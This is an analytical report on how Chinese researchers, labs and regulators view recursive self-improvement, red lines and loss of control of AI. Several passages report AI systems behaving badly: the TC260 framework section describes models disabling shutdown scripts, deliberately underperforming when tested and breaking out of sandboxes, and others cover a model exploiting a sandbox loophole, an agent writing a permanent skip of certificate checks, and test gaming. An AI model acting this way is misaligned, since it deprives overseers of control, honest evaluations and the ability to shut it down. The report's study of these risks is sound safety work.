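The procedure Φₖ is one of its own inputs, so it can rewrite itself. Zhou and colleagues call the process physical self-improvement if the procedure only ever changes the weights and the harness. The loop Zhang Peng describes requires only those changes. Wu's loop goes further because the AI redesigns its own training pipeline, which changes Φ.

A procedure that rewrites itself might still make itself worse, so Zhou and colleagues add a test that compares the old and new procedures on the same robot, with the same experience and budget. The new procedure must produce the better robot, and the gain must hold across tasks. In an invented example, a robot clears 50 tables out of 100. The old procedure raises this to 55, while the new one, also starting from 50, raises it to 58, which counts as a recursive gain. If the new procedure had started from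 the robot that already cleared 55, it would be unclear whether the better result came from the procedure or the head start. The procedure must also have no control over the tests, since a system that grades its own changes can learn to score well without getting better.

Zhou and colleagues found no published work that meets their definition. A robot's observations are noisy and capture only part of what happened, so it is hard to tell why a grasp failed. Hardware breaks, someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and some mistakes hurt people. In most systems, people still collect and review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and choose which updates to adopt.

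Checking an improvement is also slow. By a standard statistical calculation, reliably detecting a rise in a robot's success rate from 50 to 55 percent takes nearly 1,600 attempts with each version. At two minutes an attempt, the comparison would take one robot more than four days. Two hundred robots could do it in about half an hour, with enough people to pick up the glasses after each attempt. This is one reason China's manufacturing capacity matters to the embodied view. Qian reports that local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practice real tasks, partly under remote control by people.

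### Loops that run in software

Researchers in China have also built self-improving systems without bodies. Digital Trends' *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models* describes an early example from 2025, by researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua. A "judge" produces its own principles and critiques for an answer. A good match with what the developers want generates a reward that steers the model's later answers. The method replaces some human feedback, but people designed it, and the article doesn't suggest that the system could redesign it.

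ASI-Evolve, a more recent system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is closer to automated research. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, it creates variations of AI models, changes how they are trained and adjusts the data they learn from, in a continuous loop. The robot paper's lead authors work at the same university, so the embodied and software approaches don't belong to clearly separate rival groups.

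Software has an advantage because a computer can often check the result. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69 percent of them improve against a target that a machine can check for free. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a thousand copies can run at once with no physical cleanup.

But a loop isn't necessarily recursive just because its results are easy to check. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) uses a distinction by Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when a later round uses the revised improvement procedure, and effective when that procedure also yields better successors on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. Several software systems are structurally recursive. One of them, STOP, applies a code-improving program to that program's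 own code, though the underlying language model stays the same. Effective recursion is harder to find. The AIDE² team reports a series of improving research agents but says it has not decisively shown that the system's improver beats a strong baseline. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that few systems in the wider literature change their improvement procedure, and that even fewer have been shown to benefit from the change.

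Software loops are therefore further along than physical ones, though it is not clear that anyone has achieved one yet. This means Qian's contrast between the two countries describes how prominent people in China talk about AGI better than it describes what institutions there are building. Qian allows for this, since she counts MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute as attempting software RSI under other names.

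### The five levels of "The Last AI Built by Humans"

The September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere does use the term in its title, "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement". TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori* counts 35 authors. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers uploaded the paper to the preprint site arXiv on September 10, and it has not been peer-reviewed. CNA gives a publication date one week later.

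The paper ranks AI systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. CNA describes the third and fourth levels together:

- **Level 1:** The AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
- **Level 2:** The AI chooses how to upgrade itself.
- **Levels 3 and 4:** The AI works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after people have started using it.
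- **Level 5:** The AI lastingly refines the methods by which AI improves.

A hypothetical coding model keeps failing on old databases. At Level 1, engineers tell it to write 10,000 practice problems, train on them and keep the result if a test score rises. At Level 2, it chooses whether practice problems, a new tool or a different training method would help most. In the middle of the scale, it detects that customers' databases look nothing like its practice problems, requests realistic examples, and keeps adjusting when the customers change their software. At Level 5, it finds that its method of choosing practice problems is wasteful and replaces it, which improves every later round of training on any subject.

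The authors say genuine RSI also requires improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. A model that found a better training method would not meet this condition if its developers left the method out of the next version.

The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that the levels measure how independently a system works, not whether its changes help. An AI that picks its own upgrades could sit above Level 1 even if every upgrade were worthless. To get credit at the top of the review's own scale, a system needs verified evidence that its improver got better.

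According to Live Science, the paper describes several obstacles to RSI, which could require enormous investments in computing power, as well as people to confirm that each round brought a meaningful gain. Building a successor is pointless if developing and testing it costs more than it is worth. The paper also calls for a reliable way to tell whether a system is becoming more capable or only exploiting weaknesses in its tests, which AI models often do.

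The authors also hope that RSI will cut the labor and computing costs of building large models. They list computing costs as an obstacle too, which is consistent with this hope if a large early investment pays for itself through cheaper models later. Whether it would depends on how quickly returns diminish, which also determines whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

The paper bears directly on Qian's argument because it describes the route as relatively clear for software engineering and harder for robotics and scientific discovery. It comes from researchers at some of the same institutions whose leaders stress embodiment. It doesn't contradict Zhou Bowen, who puts physical interaction at the end of AGI development, since AI could master software first and bodies later. But if the embodied loop is the main plan in China for self-improving AI, it is hard to explain why the paper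 treats robotics as one of the difficult cases.

Outside experts had mixed reactions to the paper. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to think AI would start generating better and better AIs by itself. He said that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. Although Bentley is skeptical of RSI, his last condition, real-world testing, is close to what the embodied school believes. Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that the paper offers no practical road map but could help people understand the technical problems. She expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, so there may never be an identifiable last AI built by humans.

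### What laboratories say they have automated

Developers in China have made several concrete claims about automation. The figures below are their own, and none of the sources that repeat them reports an independent check.

MiniMax's figure of 80 percent is the AI-generated share of newly committed code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into the company's shared files. It is little guide to how important the code was, how much people corrected it, or who decided what to write. It also seems a doubtful measure of progress toward RSI. Anthropic reported a similar share three months later, so by this measure MiniMax would have been at least level with one of the leading American developers. But Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told CNA that American companies still appeared to be several months ahead.

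"Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article by the researchers behind MiniMax's 2.7 model that CNA cites, says the model can update its memory and build complex skills while it runs reinforcement-learning experiments, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. It says this experience then feeds back into the model's learning. This claim is more relevant to self-improvement than the 80 percent figure, because it concerns how models are made rather than how much code they write. Readers would still need to know whether MiniMax's next model was better as a result.

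The Shanghai Innovation Institute says its system found more than 100 architectures, or plans for how a model's artificial neurons connect, in two days without human direction. The speed is impressive, but a computer can generate new architectures endlessly, and a design that works in a small test often works less well in a large model. The result would mean much more if the institute had trained a major model with one of these architectures and it had outperformed a model with a human-designed one.

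Z.ai's "fully self-training system" is still a plan. The company said in September 2026 that it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on this system and its next GLM models. That is at most $3 billion for both, and CNA's report doesn't say how Z.ai will divide it. The announcement is good evidence that Z.ai either takes automated training seriously or thinks its investors do. In August, DeepSeek developed a harness that lets models carry out long tasks, run code and use other software with less supervision. Both an automated researcher and an ordinary office assistant would need something like it.

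FrontierML, a benchmark that offers a rough outside comparison, gives AI agents money to spend on computing and data and measures how well they build models for 21 machine-learning tasks. The newsletter writer Jack Clark reports the results on the same page as *Import AI 482*. With $10 per task, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the test, achieved a gain of 25.5 points, against 45.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 56 for a human researcher. With $200 per task, Kimi's gain rose by only about 4 points to 29.6, while Opus's rose by about 13 to 58.8 and the human's reached 66.1. Clark co-founded Anthropic and works there, so he is not a neutral reporter, but the results suggest that developers in China would still be behind in automated research even if they had all the chips they wanted.

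### Conviction or scarce computing power?

Many prominent people in China may stress the physical world because they are convinced that intelligence requires it, or because they prefer a theory of AGI in which their shortage of advanced chips matters less. If automated coding is the main route to AGI, the central bottleneck is computing power, which companies in China lack. If AGI depends mainly on physical experience, they can draw on the country's factories and its many other places to use robots, and slow progress would give its chip industry time to catch up. Qian thinks conviction, scarcity and the government's emphasis on practical uses have probably developed together. She adds that Americans have the opposite incentive, since they have plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

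Zhang Bo is the best evidence that researchers in China pursue embodied AI out of conviction rather than because they lack chips. He thinks most approaches to AI have gone wrong by treating thought as separable from the body and its surroundings. The chip shortage can't have given him this idea, because he pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. Interest in world models doesn't require a shortage either, since Google DeepMind is also building them.

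Chip scarcity partly explains the interest in robots, but it also gives companies a strong reason to automate the software work that gets more out of each chip. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute have built AscendGYM, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents speed up kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips. An agent starts with a working kernel and tries to make it faster, within a budget and without introducing errors. Clark calls such software an essential ingredient of a Chinese version of RSI. In the institute's tests, two American models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, ranked first and second, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranked third.

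The physical route also depends on chips, so it would help a developer who is short of them less than it first appears. Developers still have to train the robot's models, and many robots practice in simulators before they handle real objects. Zhou and colleagues accept evidence from a physics simulator as physically grounded, so much of a "physical" loop could run in a data center.

Government money gives researchers another reason to emphasize robots. In Qian's translation, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists embodied AI among the fields to encourage as the country explores ways to reach AGI. She suspects that officials care less about self-improving robots than about the country's low birth rate and shrinking workforce. A laboratory director can satisfy them by talking about robots, whether or not he privately expects AI to improve itself by writing code. Researchers also influence the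 government. The plan's aim of developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel closely resembles an idea Zhou Bowen put forward in 2024.

Conviction seems to explain the senior academics' support for the embodied view better than scarcity or subsidies do, at least in Zhang Bo's case. Scarcity and subsidies more plausibly explain why companies and officials took up the idea when they did. We can't judge from these motives whether the view is correct, since people can have convenient reasons for believing something true.

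### Doubts about AGI arriving soon

Some researchers in China doubt that AI is making the progress its promoters describe. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their statements. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, says people take isolated successes with AI out of context, exaggerate them and then promise too much. Zhu Song-chun calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He directs a state-backed program to develop AGI, so he evidently doesn't doubt that people can build it. He complains that public attention to large models has pushed more fundamental research to the margins.

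Other statements in Fu's collection are weaker evidence about AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is concerned about waste when he warns against every province building its own AI industry. Sun Weimin says large models are overhyped and have some way to go before they serve as production tools, but he is an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, which has its own foundation model to offer, said in 2023 that repeatedly developing such models wastes resources and that developers should build applications on a small number of them.

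Fu describes this skepticism as the prevailing consensus, citing a survey published in March 2023 in which most experts had negative attitudes toward the development of large language models. He acknowledges that the survey predates China's first AI chatbot and that some of the experts may have changed their minds. It is too old to show what researchers think now. The newer quotations are mostly from 2024 and 2025, before companies were claiming that AI wrote most of their code.

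Others think AGI is the wrong thing to worry about. Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, considers it more important for China to bring useful AI to everyone than to chase AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, holds a similar view, though he speaks as an executive. Neither view includes a prediction of when AGI will arrive, so someone who expected it in three years could agree with both.

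Few of these skeptics give dates. Believers in the embodied route give the clearest reason to expect a long wait, which is that a process that depends on robots can't move much faster than robots can gather experience. Qian contrasts this with the timelines of many American executives, who speak in months. Not everyone in China expects a long wait. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose post went viral in September, thinks AI will write kernels as well as he does within a year. He was forecasting only one skill, but it matters for speeding up the next model, and AI can acquire it without a body.

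## What dangers do Chinese researchers see in self-improving AI?

China's best-known scientists who warn about advanced AI mainly fear that people will lose control of it. Most see self-improvement as one of several ways this could happen, and some of their strongest statements concern any AI smarter than people, however it came about.

### Warnings from senior scientists

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, argued in a 2015 article that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, partly because they might be able to improve themselves recursively. He was mostly hopeful. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he thought a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people and help them overcome their physical limits, though he added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

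In 2021 he and six co-authors published a much darker paper on technical countermeasures against the risks of AGI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes what appears to be the same paper and names another co-author, Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory and had briefed the Politburo on AI. He and his co-authors feared that an AGI would improve itself recursively, set off an intelligence explosion and far surpass human cognitive ability. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

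The three scientists traced the danger to models that people can't interpret, algorithms and hardware that may be unreliable, and machine "consciousness" that may be uncontrollable. They recommended studying how AI systems work, aligning and controlling them, and setting standards for their design, training, data and security. But according to the essay on the three scientists, they used "consciousness" in two ways. In one passage it seems to mean the ability to learn as efficiently as people do, which they wanted to develop. Elsewhere it means the quality that would let a machine evade control. The paper's warning is clear, but it is hard to draw a workable plan from it.

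Gao called AGI a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in July 2024. This is consistent with the paper, which is about what would happen if AGI arrived rather than when it would arrive. Huang has long expected AGI around 2045, and by 2025 he wanted to speed up work on defenses rather than slow down work on capabilities.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory worries that research on capabilities is advancing faster than research on safety. In July 2024, in his first public appearance as the laboratory's director, he and Andrew Yao called for an urgent shift of effort toward safety. Zhou proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The rule is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle depends on how the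 axes are scaled.

Zhou also proposes, in more detail, a "ladder" of safety techniques. On the lowest rung, developers train a model on examples of good behavior. On the middle one, they intervene in the system to control it more precisely. On the top one, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps refining its understanding of human values. A self-improving system could use that ability to catch its own mistakes, but it would have to rely on its own judgment to do so, even if that judgment were flawed. Several techniques on the ladder, such as interpreting a model's internal workings, are still research goals that developers can't rely on.

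Zhang Bo of Tsinghua argues that people must give a machine some freedom and initiative for it to become intelligent, so they can't also expect complete obedience. He has said that if machines surpass human intelligence, "we will lose control over them". He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan strategically.

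Zhang wants legal limits and public scrutiny to address deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wants rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedial measures prepared in advance. He gave his best-known speech on losing control of AI in 2022, and by 2023 he was calling for evaluation during the design of autonomous systems. His warnings and remedies don't depend on AI improving itself, but RSI would make the conflict worse, because a system that chooses its own improvements needs more freedom than one that carries out an engineer's instructions.

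The evidence here on the views of Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng comes mostly from texts they wrote or endorsed with others. In October 2023, Yao and Xue, a technology policy scholar rather than an AI researcher, published a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked progress could end in an enormous loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They also set out the safety research they thought necessary and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yi Zeng warned the UN Security Council about human extinction and has publicly supported international red lines for AI.

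Ya-Qin Zhang, Yao, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell are founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and elsewhere. Zhang and Yao signed its London Declaration in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expect people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and think biological misuse will follow soon after. They mention losing control of increasingly autonomous AI as one of the challenges still ahead. Zhang and Yao may therefore see misuse as the more urgent danger, but the participants had met to discuss AI-enabled attacks and would naturally put those first.

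### The Beijing red lines

The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced the best-known statement on self-improvement that senior scientists from China have signed. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao among the signatories, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai (then called Zhipu), also signed.

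IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits, one of which is that AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories specify that this covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability as well as making an exact copy, so a developer can't avoid the limit by saying that its model built a separate successor. The other four limits concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out harmful cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of the other dangers.

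People often shorten this red line in ways that change its meaning. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), for example, quotes it as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, leaving out "be able to" and "and assistance". The shorter version would allow a company to let AI build the next model entirely by itself as long as someone gave permission, while the original also requires people to take part in the work.

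The original doesn't define "improve" or specify how large that part must be. It also doesn't specify who must approve, or whether they must approve each change or only the project as a whole. These gaps matter when applying the limit to what AI companies do.

| Practice | Human approval | Human assistance | Within the red line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks a model for training code, checks it and adds it to the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
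| An AI agent designs and runs experiments overnight, and an engineer reviews the best result | For the project, perhaps not for each change | A little | Unclear |
| Managers authorize an AI system to build its successor without help | Yes | No | No |
| An AI agent trains an improved copy of itself without permission | No | No | No |

AI-written training code therefore doesn't cross the line if people ask for it and check it, even if AI writes 80 percent of it. The share of changes that nobody examined would be more revealing. Much of the work that Anthropic describes as completed with only high-level human supervision probably belongs in the second row, where the statement is unclear. Yesky's *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, a Chinese press guide to Anthropic's stages of automation, points out that AI could move from running whole experiments to working alone without any breakthrough. If so, a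 developer could cross the line without noticing when it happened.

The words "be able to" make the limit stricter still. Read literally, they forbid a model that could build its successor unaided, even if its developer never lets it try. That would rule out the automated AI researcher OpenAI wants in 2028. Z.ai, whose chief executive Zhang Peng agreed to the limit, is now raising money for a "fully self-training system". The company may intend to keep engineers involved, in which case "fully" is an exaggeration. Otherwise, the system would violate the limit.

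The signatories knew that the red lines needed more work and called for methods to make them testable before AI came close to crossing them. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, though they gave no numbers. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would stay within the limits, using experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. But an experiment can show that a model can improve itself much more easily than it can show that the model can't, since a model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or because it hid what it could do.

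The statement is not binding. According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day of the meeting, and the officials were enthusiastic. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of government policy. The 25 researchers outside China whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favored measures to make AI companies more transparent.

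### Faulty tests, weaker rules and inherited mistakes

Senior scientists tend to describe the danger as a machine that escapes human authority, while technical papers describe smaller failures that could add up to the same result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives the most thorough list of these failures. Eleven of its twelve authors work at Renmin University of China and the other at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, though some of the evidence they survey comes from outside China.

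They start with an ordinary learning system:

h = A(B, E)

E is the system's experience, and h is the way of behaving that it learns. B is its inductive bias, the preferences that determine how it generalizes from experience. Engineers usually fix B in advance. In RSI, the system improves B and can also rewrite U, the function that updates B. A coding model might prefer short programs (B) and use a routine to test whether a different preference would work better (U). Once the model can rewrite that routine, a mistake in one round can affect every later round. Pu and colleagues' definition of RSI allows people to keep approving changes during this process, so RSI in their sense could stay within the Beijing red line.

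The first failure they describe is a faulty evaluator, which can reward a system for exploiting a test's weaknesses. Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept updates rose while the system's answers became less correct when checked externally. If the system can also revise the test, a higher score may only mean that the test has become easier.

Even without an attack, further training on harmless data or accumulated experience can also erode a model's safety training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and its developers accept any new version that scores no more than one point below the last. After 20 versions, the model could be refusing only 79 percent, even though every version passed. The developers could catch the decline by also comparing each version with the original. A system that chooses what to learn from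 or how to reward itself can make the decline worse by reinforcing the unwanted behavior.

The most concrete evidence concerns mistakes that later versions of an AI system inherit. Roesner and Kohno experimented with Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. They contaminated its tests with tasks that used self-signed certificates. Programs use certificates to confirm that they are connected to the right server, and a self-signed certificate is one that no outside party has vouched for. The first agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

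The experiment tested only one system, and the researchers had contaminated its tests on purpose. Still, it shows that cleaning up the tests afterward may not be enough, because the successors already have the fault. It also suggests how this could happen by accident, since developers make mistakes in their tests.

Pu and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Assess improvements with an evaluator that the system can't influence.
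- Repeat earlier safety checks whenever the method of improvement changes.
- Require authorization for any change to the rules of behavior.
- Record what changed and why, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version.
- Test each new method of improvement against the old one, as Zhou and colleagues propose for robots.

The system must not control these safeguards. If it can rewrite its own audit records or the procedure for undoing changes, people could lose control gradually while every record looked normal. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but Pu and colleagues find that evaluations of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus mainly on gains in ability, and less on whether safety rules survive and people can still intervene. The proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they would work together over many generations of AI.

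A DeepSeek paper sometimes appears in this debate. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites it as a sign that companies in China know about the risks, and notes that Liang Wenfeng is a co-author. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) do write in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that "agent execution is untrustworthy", but they are writing about the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. They mean that operators should expect agents to damage files, use up resources or disrupt other work. This is normal engineering caution and doesn't tell us what DeepSeek's researchers think about RSI. Liang is the last of well over 100 authors, so the sentence may not be his.

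### How the official wording changed

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has become more direct about loss of control each year. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards body for cybersecurity, has published three versions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the wording of the first two. The last row of the table paraphrases the Chinese text of the third, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

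| Version | Date | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | One can't rule out that future AI will obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
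| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of learning by itself and improving itself recursively; people should be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control |

The first two versions describe RSI as something that might happen one day. In the third, the drafters say that RSI has begun to appear and treat only its consequences as uncertain. This goes further than much of the research, in which clear cases of recursive improvement are rare or absent. The drafters may be using a looser definition of RSI, or they may have relied on what companies say about their own automation.

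Version 3.0 also lists behavior already observed in AI models, without naming the models or developers. Some models reportedly kept working after being ordered to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some deliberately performed worse or hid their actions when they detected that they were being tested. Others broke out of isolation and hacked into real systems to improve their test scores. TC260 warns that such behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests would be especially serious in an improvement loop, which uses tests to decide what to keep.

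Beijing News' *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided TC260's work. It names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own data and technology center, and mentions other research institutes and companies without naming them. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies took part. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar mix of participants for version 2.0. These accounts name institutions and not people, so we can't attribute the sentence about self-acceleration to any particular researcher. Because the regulator guided the work, that sentence is also an official position, even if researchers suggested it.

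Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is mainly concerned with AI agents. He said models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and could now affect the physical world. The framework is non-binding guidance, but he expects regulators to measure companies against it. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. In May 2026, three government bodies had already told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. An agent that runs experiments on its own successor would presumably fall under such rules, but they don't seem to have been written with RSI in mind.

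### Is AI a manageable technology?

Many people in China think that talk of runaway AI distracts from problems that regulators can already see and deal with. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing regards AI as something like electricity or the car, enormously beneficial and "ultimately manageable through regulation". He said in the same article, published by Gulf News in September 2026, that Chinese policy concentrates on "real, present-day harms". Tse is a policy analyst describing the government's approach, so his comments don't show that AI researchers agree.

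Some researchers do hold similar views, including Gong Ke, who puts useful AI ahead of AGI. Before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo called the unreliability of neural networks "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", and pointed to biased algorithms and deepfakes. A good argument for this order of priorities is that fraud already has victims and a regulator can find out whether a rule reduces it, while nobody can yet test a rule against an intelligence explosion.

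Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, sets the more extreme risks aside for a different reason. He wonders whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies are debating, and says that China's developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks". Huawei sells AI chips, so faster development would also benefit the company.

Those who take RSI seriously argue that AI may improve too quickly to be made safe the way electricity was. Regulators made electricity and cars safer over decades by studying accidents and then changing the rules. That method requires a technology that changes slowly enough for people to learn from one version before the next arrives. AI, unlike a car, might also design its own successors. If AI came to do most AI research and progress sped up, developers might release several generations in the time it takes to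 investigate one accident. If progress stays near its present pace, the comparison with electricity is fair. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and there is still little evidence on that.

Xu's argument has weakened since Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing in 2026. That one test doesn't show that the model could improve itself. But American developers have reported similar behavior, so the same problems can appear before Chinese models fully catch up. Waiting to feel the risks would also leave safety research further behind capability, the imbalance Zhou Bowen wants to avoid.

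Tse says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in China and the United States largely agree on what the risks are but describe and rank them differently. He also says that sudden gains in ability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the worrying pace of automated AI development have all made AI a higher priority in Beijing.

Work on present harms can also reduce the risks of RSI. Zhang Bo has complained for years that neural networks are hard to explain and control, and those weaknesses would matter more in a system that rewrites itself. The instruction to skip certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment was inherited, but it was also an ordinary security flaw that a good code review might have caught. But a government can't deal with RSI only by regulating how people use AI. For example, a company could obey China's ban on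 making AI avatars of people without their consent while its models lost a little of their safety training with each generation.

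## Do researchers in China think AI development should slow down?

Only a few researchers in China have publicly responded to American calls to slow AI development, and most of them opposed the calls. The opponents object to who is asking, to the terms, or to restricting all frontier AI when only some systems may be dangerous. None of those who responded is reported to have claimed that self-improving AI is safe.

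### What Amodei proposed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the leading laboratories to slow work on their most powerful models so that safety work could keep up. He also wanted a worldwide slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation and be much harder to achieve. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

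In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that he urged Washington to tighten controls on advanced chips and to act against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) and the theft of model weights. He believed these measures, if carried out well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

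### Replies from engineers

Exame quotes three people who build or have built models in China. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on X that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but those still building their careers can't. He argued that a slowdown is a precaution for market leaders but could shut newcomers out of frontier development before they had a chance to compete.

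Exame dates Zhang's post to September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, so he was presumably answering earlier calls for a slowdown. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) report that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had all said in June and July that safety might require slower development.

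After the essay, Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on the Qwen models, complained that Americans were telling him to slow down just when people in China were trying to speed up. He told American executives to stop pretending that they needed permission to operate. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, wrote that the mission had been AGI only the day before, and asked why the same people always get to define the game and then change its rules.

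These three posts are about who would lose out from a slowdown and who gets to decide on one. A person could agree with all three and still worry about losing control of AI. The posts are poor evidence of how common such views are, because X is blocked in mainland China and people there who post on it are writing largely for foreigners.

### The Hong Kong forum

Three senior figures responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026. Tsinghua University organized the forum with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore.

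Amodei and Altman had both published new essays two days earlier. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei now wanted a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities. He also wanted a US safety body to have the power to block unsafe jumps in ability. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

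Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum that "development is paramount". He said regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy and shouldn't hold it back over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's position is closer to Amodei's than his slogan suggests. He co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned of catastrophe from an AGI that improves itself, and a system that redesigns itself might well do both of the things he wants to restrict. A speed limit on RSI would therefore cover many of the same systems as his restrictions. But if a new model were more capable than the last one and stayed within its design, Gao would let its developer go ahead, while Amodei would make the developer wait.

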